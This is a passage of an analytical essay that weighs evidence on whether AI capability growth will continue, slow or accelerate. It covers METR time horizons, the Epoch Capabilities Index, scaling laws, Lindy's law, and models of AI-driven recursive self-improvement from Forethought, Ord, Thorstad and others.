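| Which tasks happen to be in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent AI models |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually small, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

METR's method can give odd results near the end of its range. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

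Most of these problems affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short, which could change the doubling time.

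The trend METR measures can change with the tasks it uses. When METR switched to new tasks, the measured time horizons of recent AI models rose, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This made progress look faster, although no AI model had changed.

Equal steps on METR's plot may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper does not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

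Longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, where difficulty rises slowly, or a steep one, where it rises quickly. Even if AI kept improving at the same pace, the horizons would shoot up in a flat stretch and seem to level off in a steep one. Before reading a bend in the plot as a limit on AI, anyone would need to check whether the difficulty of the tasks explains it.

### The results from November 2026

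*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

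Training may explain the difference. Developers improve AI models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but it is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. If AI progress does level off, judgement is a likely place. But one low score shows only where AI stands today. GPT-2 would have failed nearly all of METR's longer coding tasks too. We need to repeat the same judgement tests on several generations of AI models to see whether progress is slow or has stopped.

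The best evidence for slower growth comes from real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than in METR's tests. It compares the length of research task that OpenAI's AI completes 80% of the time with the length METR's trend would predict. Between June and October 2026, the actual length grew much more slowly than the predicted one, and the gap widened.

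Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job that AI can take over. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. But Naam's figures show slower growth, not a ceiling, and they cover less than half a year. They may also depend on which jobs employees choose to give an AI, and employees may choose harder ones as it improves.

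### A straight line on the Epoch index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since 2024 it has risen in roughly a straight line, by about 15 points a year, faster than before.

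The index's straight line is compatible with METR's exponential, though it may look less impressive. Like an Elo rating, the index is closer to a logarithm than to a count. Statisticians estimate the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the AI models together, and equal gains in ability multiply the odds of passing a given test by the same factor. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability from METR's data in a similar way, their scores matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly, so a steady rise in those scores corresponds to an exponential rise in the horizons.

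Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that its data come mainly from programming and mathematics, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

The latest figures for Anthropic show another acceleration. The company calculates its own version of the index, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an article in The Indian Express, quotes METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's AI models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). A nearby ceiling would slow the rise instead. The estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change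 of pace. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Why test scores flatten at the top

Most AI tests, or benchmarks, report the percentage of correct answers. Such a score has to level off, however quickly AI improves. Imagine an AI whose odds of answering correctly triple every year:

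| Year | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 27 | 3.6% | – |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 6.4 points |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 points |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 points |
| 4 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 points |
| 5 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 points |
| 6 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 points |

The AI improves by the same factor every year, but its score follows an S-curve that levels off at 100%. The scores would mislead anyone who looked only at years 0 to 2, when progress seems to take off, or only at years 4 to 6, when it seems to die out. If a tenth of the answers in the test's key are wrong, even an AI that answers every question correctly will score only about 90%.

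METR's tasks include a set of difficult machine-learning research problems. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. On two others, the success rate rose to 100%, from 25% on one and 50% on the other. Even a much better model would score the same 100%, so these three tasks can't measure any further improvement.

Researchers need harder tests to keep measuring AI progress, and these tests are expensive. METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on a single task, and many of those people fail. A METR statistician estimated that the organization has measured human completion times for only about five of its 30 longest tasks. If AI can soon do every task that people can afford to build, the measurements of its progress will end without having shown a ceiling.

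### What each improvement costs

The clearest case of diminishing returns in AI comes from scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's errors fall as its developers use more computing power to train it. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that the error in predicting the next word of a text follows a power law:

error = a × C^(−0.05)

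C is the computing power used in training and a is a constant. Cutting the error by a given percentage always requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. A 10% cut takes about eight times as much computing power, and another 10% cut takes about eight times as much again.

| Computing power | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

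The formula has no ceiling other than zero error. Later versions add a constant for irreducible error, since nobody can predict every word a person will write. But a small drop in average error could still mean a large gain in ability, because the drop may come from a few words that are very hard to predict, such as the result of a long calculation.

With returns like these, progress stays steady only if computing power grows exponentially. Progress in computer chips depended on growing research effort in the same way. To see what would happen if this growth in computing power slowed, suppose that computing power has been quadrupling every year and is the only thing driving progress, and that the time horizon has been doubling every four months.

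| Growth in computing power from now on | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Quadruples every year | Doubles every 4 months |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every 8 months |
| Rises by the same amount every year, equal to today's total | Doubles after 7 months, then after another 11, 18 and 28 |
| Stays the same | Stops |

Only the last row produces a ceiling, and it would hold only until someone built more computers or found a better way to use them. In the third row, each doubling takes about 59% longer than the one before, so growth slows sharply, but the horizon still eventually passes any given length.

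Some slowdown in the growth of computing power seems inevitable. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the cost triples every year, it would exceed $100 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy, in about ten and a half years. Cheaper chips would postpone the slowdown but could not prevent it.

Progress could also slow because developers can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning as quickly. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. Developers can give reinforcement learning a hundred times more computing power by taking it from other uses when its share is 1%, but only twice as much when its share is half. After that,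 its computing power can't grow faster than the total.

METR's November results don't show that slowdown yet, at least on tasks with checkable answers. METR is also confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributes most of it to AI's help with research. So computing power is not the only input that matters, but it was still growing quickly throughout, and nobody has tested how long the other improvements would continue without that growth.

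### Alexander's case against unexplained S-curves

In a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander mostly attacks forecasts that have no such account of inputs. He collects cases in which experts kept predicting that a trend was about to flatten. The United Nations repeatedly forecast that the fall in birth rates would slow, and energy forecasters expected year after year that the growth of solar power would level off. He puts the curve by Ge and colleagues first. The receding marathon limits would also fit his list.

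These examples show that people often see a ceiling too early, but Alexander chose them because the predictions failed. A fair test would also include predicted slowdowns that did happen. He is also a little harsh on Ge and colleagues, who offered their curve as an alternative that deserved consideration and did not claim it was a rigorous forecast.

It is still reasonable for him to demand that anyone predicting a slowdown explain its cause, and he expects the explanation to cover the growth of data centres and progress in algorithms. For people with no explanation, he proposes Lindy's law as a default: a trend of unknown cause will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

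The reasoning is that we have no special place in the trend's history. If we happen to look at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that we are in the first half, in which case at least as much lies ahead as behind. More generally, for a trend that has lasted T years,

chance that it lasts at least s more years = T / (T + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7. The chance of the trend ending within the next two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the chance of it ending within the next seven is 50%. Seven years is therefore the median remaining time, though Alexander calls it the average. The average under this formula is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long.

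### Testing the rule

The airspeed record and chess engine ratings both rose for decades and then flattened, so we can apply the rule at different dates and compare the results.

| Trend | Date of forecast | Even odds of ending by | Actually flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record, from 1912 | 1944 | 1976 | 1976 |
| Airspeed record, from 1912 | 1970 | 2028 | 1976 |
| Chess engine ratings, from 1984 | 2001 | 2018 | about 2022 |
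| Chess engine ratings, from 1984 | 2018 | 2052 | about 2022 |

For any trend, the rule's forecast is too short in the first half, right at the midpoint, and increasingly too long after that. These errors balance over the trend's whole life, so the rule gives fair odds to someone who applies it at a random time, but those odds don't show when the end is near. In 1970, the rule would have given the airspeed record only a 9% chance of stalling within six years.

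A bigger difficulty is deciding when the trend began. Alexander writes that the relevant period is the time since the trend last changed. METR's and Epoch AI's measurements both show that the pace changed in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models came out.

| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a field of research, 1956 | 70 years | 3% |
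| The "scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 55% |

All three are defensible, but for different questions. The last row concerns the current fast pace, which could end with a return to the slower growth of 2019 to 2024. The rule predicts only how long a trend keeps its shape, not what comes next, so an acceleration would also count as an end. Neither the 22% nor the 55% is therefore the chance that AI reaches a ceiling.

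We also know more than the rule assumes. Seven more years of doubling every four months would multiply the time horizon by about two million, from 16 hours to nearly 17,000 years of full-time work. If that required computing power to keep quadrupling every year, developers would need about 16,000 times as much as they have now. Anyone who doubts they could pay for that has a reason to expect the trend to slow sooner. Alexander accepts this kind of reasoning, and reports that forecasters who study the inputs expect AI to keep scaling at the current rate for only another few years, after which AI's own contribution to research may speed it up.

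## Could AI that improves AI outrun diminishing returns?

AI developers use AI in their own work, so a better AI may help them build a better one still. By contrast, when Sabastian Sawe ran a marathon in under two hours, his speed did nothing to train the next record holder. If AI's help with research grows fast enough, it could make up for the research getting harder, and AI might avoid the diminishing returns that slow athletes and scientists.

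### Good's argument and Chalmers's premise

Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than they can. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

This shows at most that each machine can design a better one, not how much better or how soon. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers added a premise about the size of the improvements. In the version Thorstad quotes, increases in intelligence always "lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems". Suppose a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Intelligence then passes ten times its starting level after 25 generations and a thousand times after 73.

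The premise fails if the gains shrink. If they are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Every machine still designs a better one, as Good expected, but intelligence levels off about 21% above the start. If the gains shrink more slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence grows without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double.

Chalmers offered little evidence that the gains stay proportionate. His example was Alan Turing, who helped produce the computer even though, in Chalmers's view, he was only slightly better than an average person at designing machines. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are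 different things. And Turing's machines couldn't design anything, so they aren't evidence that design ability passes from one generation to the next.

These objections leave the premise with little support, but nobody has shown that the gains halve each time either. To choose between the two, we need to know how much more research each improvement takes than the one before.

### When software does the research

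Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, models this. It assumes that AI can already do every part of AI research and that the number of computers stays fixed, so all progress comes from better software.

In the simplest version, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same computers can then run two AI researchers, and four after another doubling. But research also gets harder, so each doubling takes more papers than the last, and whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many more.

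| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if they triple | Time taken | Papers needed if they rise by half | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If the number of papers needed for each doubling triples each time, progress slows down. If it rises by half each time, progress speeds up, and the waits between doublings add up to only eight months, so the model predicts infinitely many doublings by then. Returns diminish in both cases, because each doubling takes more papers than the last.

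Forethought measures the difficulty of research with r, the number of times software performance doubles when the total research done so far doubles. For performance to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now at work, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

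2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold improvement | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 months | Infinite after 3.4 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | Exponential |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 4.5 years | Slower than exponential |
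| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years | Linear |

With r = 2, the waiting times between doublings form a convergent series, so performance grows without limit in a finite time. A ceiling would require the gains themselves to form such a series. With r = 0.5, performance rises from 1 to 2 in the first month, from 2 to 4 in the next two, and from 4 to 8 in the next four. This growth of one unit a month is slow but has no ceiling. No constant value of r above zero produces a ceiling in this model. For progress to level off, r has to fall towards zero as the software improves.

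An explosion requires both a high r and research input that rises in step with performance. The β that Bloom and colleagues estimated for computer chips corresponds to an r of about 5, well above 1. Chip progress still didn't explode, because people did the research for most of the period studied, and making chips denser didn't increase the number of chip designers.

### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over their work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought collects estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

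| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning Atari games and similar tasks from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard form | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The image recognition estimate is the most relevant of these to modern AI, and its 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. That range doesn't include any error from using the number of researchers to measure research effort. The estimate for algorithms in general is much rougher. It comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

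Forethought then raises its best guess for r to about 1 to 4, because these figures mostly measure how much computing power a task needs and leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. But researchers' computing power grew throughout the years these estimates cover, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. Forethought therefore lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed number of computers.

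That range includes every row of the table above, from linear growth to an explosion within months. The adjustments also rest largely on judgement, and each is large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other. Forethought considers a software explosion reasonably likely but isn't confident either way, which seems about right given such weak evidence.

If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress could still be fast at first. At r = 0.7, if the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in those ten months. Forethought thinks this may be similar to how much the best AI systems now improve each year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

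### Does machine design work like chess?

In January 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to challenge Good's "unquestionably" in a post for Princeton CITP. For more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially, but the ratings of chess programs had risen only in a straight line. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines worked the same way, with each large increase in a machine's intelligence making it only slightly better at design. If design ability grows with the logarithm of intelligence I, then

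dI/dt = k log I

A machine with an intelligence of one million would make progress only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of one thousand. Over time T, intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten acknowledged that nobody knows whether machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible and put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

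The argument's weak point is its choice of scale. Elo ratings are based on the logarithm of the odds of winning, and chess results don't show whether the ability to design machines would follow the rating or the odds. If it followed the odds, it would grow as a power of intelligence, which can be much faster than logarithmic growth.

For AI research, how much computing power a program needs may matter more than its rating, because if it needs half as much, twice as many copies can run on the same hardware. By that measure, the estimate of r for chess is 0.8. In Forethought's model, performance would then grow as the fourth power of time, which is much slower than an explosion but much faster than Felten's near-straight line. This assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much research, but Ord points out that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which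 would reduce the benefit.

Felten's argument succeeds against the word "unquestionably". It gives no support to a ceiling, because T log T passes every level eventually.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad argues against something more specific than fast progress. His target is the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons for doubt:

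- Such a claim is extraordinary and needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, after adjusting for inflation. In the 2000s it produced less than one.
- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the whole can become at most ten times faster.
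- Physical limits get in the way. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than its inputs. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and modelling oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains.

Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity compounds into a very large one over many cycles of self-improvement. This is true, but research effort compounds too. With r = 2, the research needed for a doubling grows 32-fold over ten doublings, while the number of AI researchers grows 1,024-fold. Harder ideas stop an explosion only if difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and r measures whether it does.

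Thorstad's argument about inputs is also somewhat weaker now. He wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of performance that consistently rose exponentially. METR's time horizon now looks like one, at least for tasks with checkable answers. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, faster than the computing power used to train AI, which has grown about four- to fivefold a year. Thorstad could fairly reply, though, that exponential growth in one kind of task is much less than he asked for.

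Thorstad's argument about how long fast growth can last is much stronger. A 1960 model of world population fitted the past well and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites shows the population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The estimates of r have the same weakness, because they come from a limited period and can't show what r will be after software has improved a thousandfold.

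Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, since fixed hardware can support only so much capability. It sees no reason for that limit to be just above the first AI that can automate AI research. So the two sides agree that growth would eventually slow, but disagree about how much progress would come first. If r stayed at 2 for only ten doublings, software would become a thousand times more efficient in little more than three months. That wouldn't make AI a thousand times more intelligent, but the effect could still be large.

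Progress can also speed up despite diminishing returns for reasons other than a growing number of AI copies. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives the examples of writing, printing and digital networks, which let more people work in parallel and spared them from repeating what others had already done.

### Why the time per cycle matters

In Forethought's simplest model, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a better AI before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite by a definite date.

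If each cycle takes at least six months, only a limited number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however large the improvements are. For capability to become infinite by a definite date, two conditions have to hold:

1. The generation times form a convergent series, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period.
2. The gains do not form a convergent series, so that capability eventually passes any level.

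Even very large gains per cycle can't make capability infinite by a definite date if the cycles shorten too slowly. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the times form the harmonic series, which adds up to infinity, so capability is still finite at any given date. This is true even if every cycle multiplies capability A by 2^A. If instead the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, the times add up to about 101 years, and capability passes every finite level before then, although each gain is smaller than the last.

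Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Some loops may take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it. But these affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably soon run out of improvements. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

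Forethought replies that training can get faster too. If better algorithms make training 30 times more efficient, developers can use a factor of three to finish in a third of the time and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. They could keep shortening training by repeating this, so Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Ord answers that this would work for a while, but that training time would then reach some minimum.

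Even if improvement cycles have a minimum length, progress could be extremely fast. If every cycle took a month and doubled performance, AI would improve 4,096-fold in a year. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would begin at today's exponential rate, speed up as AI shortened the cycles, and settle into a much faster exponential once they could get no shorter. Growth would then slow as it approached a ceiling, forming an S-curve. Even without an intelligence explosion, an AI that made research ten times faster would produce a decade's progress every year.

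His analysis also implies that an explosion would be hard to recognise. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but the measure would not reach infinity by any fixed date, even if the pattern continued forever. A few months of measurements can't show how short the cycles will eventually become.

### Running out of computers and experiments

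AI systems that do research still need chips to test their ideas. According to an estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and about 90% for other work, mostly experiments. If the number of AI researchers doubled but the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have half as much computing power for experiments.

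How much this would slow research depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure this trade-off from past spending, but it was inconclusive. Forethought gives several reasons for optimism. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers could catch design mistakes before running an experiment. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth as much computing power, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones.

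A more serious possibility is that many better algorithms only help at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, better algorithms help until A reaches 100 and capability reaches 10,000. After that, further improvements to the algorithms add nothing, so capability has a true ceiling of 10,000 until someone builds more computers.

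There is evidence that past progress favoured large scales, but the reason is unclear. Good algorithms may need a lot of computing power. Or researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have larger ones every year, in which case they might find different improvements if the hardware stopped growing.

Progress can also stall if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step ends up needing almost no computing power, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at, and progress then slows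 until the other parts improve.

More computers would relieve many of these bottlenecks, and better AI could help pay for them by bringing in revenue. But that loop is slower, because companies have to raise money, make chips and build data centres. Local opposition can also block data centres, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

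### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use the available data to ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or computing power. They multiply three quantities, and the answer is yes if the product is greater than 1:

1. **Return to research.** This is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort, which equals r when both grow steadily. They estimate that each has been tripling every year, so the result is 1.
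2. **Effect of better algorithms on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their estimate of 6.5, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. **Effect of capability on research.** This is how much a one-point rise in the index increases research productivity. Nobody has measured it directly.

The product exceeds 1 if the last quantity is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. One point is how much higher Claude Opus 4.8 scores than Opus 4.7.

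For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, to Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and writing code is only part of research.

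Still, the threshold is much less certain than a single figure of 15% suggests. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates of that rate listed in the paper vary widely. This table changes only that rate and keeps the paper's other assumptions.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
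| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. So the calculation is more useful as a list of what needs measuring than as proof that feedback is still too weak. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

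### What AI contributes to AI research

AI's role in AI research has changed quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' choices of what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. The AI's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

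The first figure is a poor measure of progress, since eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many discoveries. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule behind Thorstad's point about algorithms. Speeding up one step makes the slower steps matter more. The 64% figure is more interesting because choosing a direction is one of the steps that could hold AI back, but it comes from the company that makes the AI.

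Results from independent tests are less impressive. METR studied a public competition to speed up the training of a small language model, in which people had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that didn't work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

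*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches may pick a lot of fruit very quickly and then stop being useful. This fits the competition result, since people had already made many of the easy improvements. But the test shows only what those six models could do, and their successors might do better, just as a better robot could reach higher branches.

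AI progress might also accelerate in only some areas. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, acceleration is more likely to continue in narrow abilities, such as coding, than in all abilities. AI could then become much better at making training efficient while improving slowly at work that requires judgement.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall because its measurements show no flattening so far. This is weak evidence, because the early part of an S-curve doesn't flatten either.

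The best evidence that feedback has begun to matter is the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR attributes mostly to AI's help with research. But a one-time increase in speed doesn't mean progress will keep accelerating. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and the benefit then stops growing, progress will be faster for a while, but ideas will keep getting harder to find. If progress sped up again with the next generation of models, without faster growth in staff or computing power, that would be much stronger evidence for Good's argument.

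Forecasters were divided even before these results. In August 2025, METR asked experts and people with strong forecasting records about the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20% chance that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029, while the median forecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. That is a different event, and it could happen without an explosion, because an AI might build its successor entirely by itself even if each successor takes longer to build than the last.
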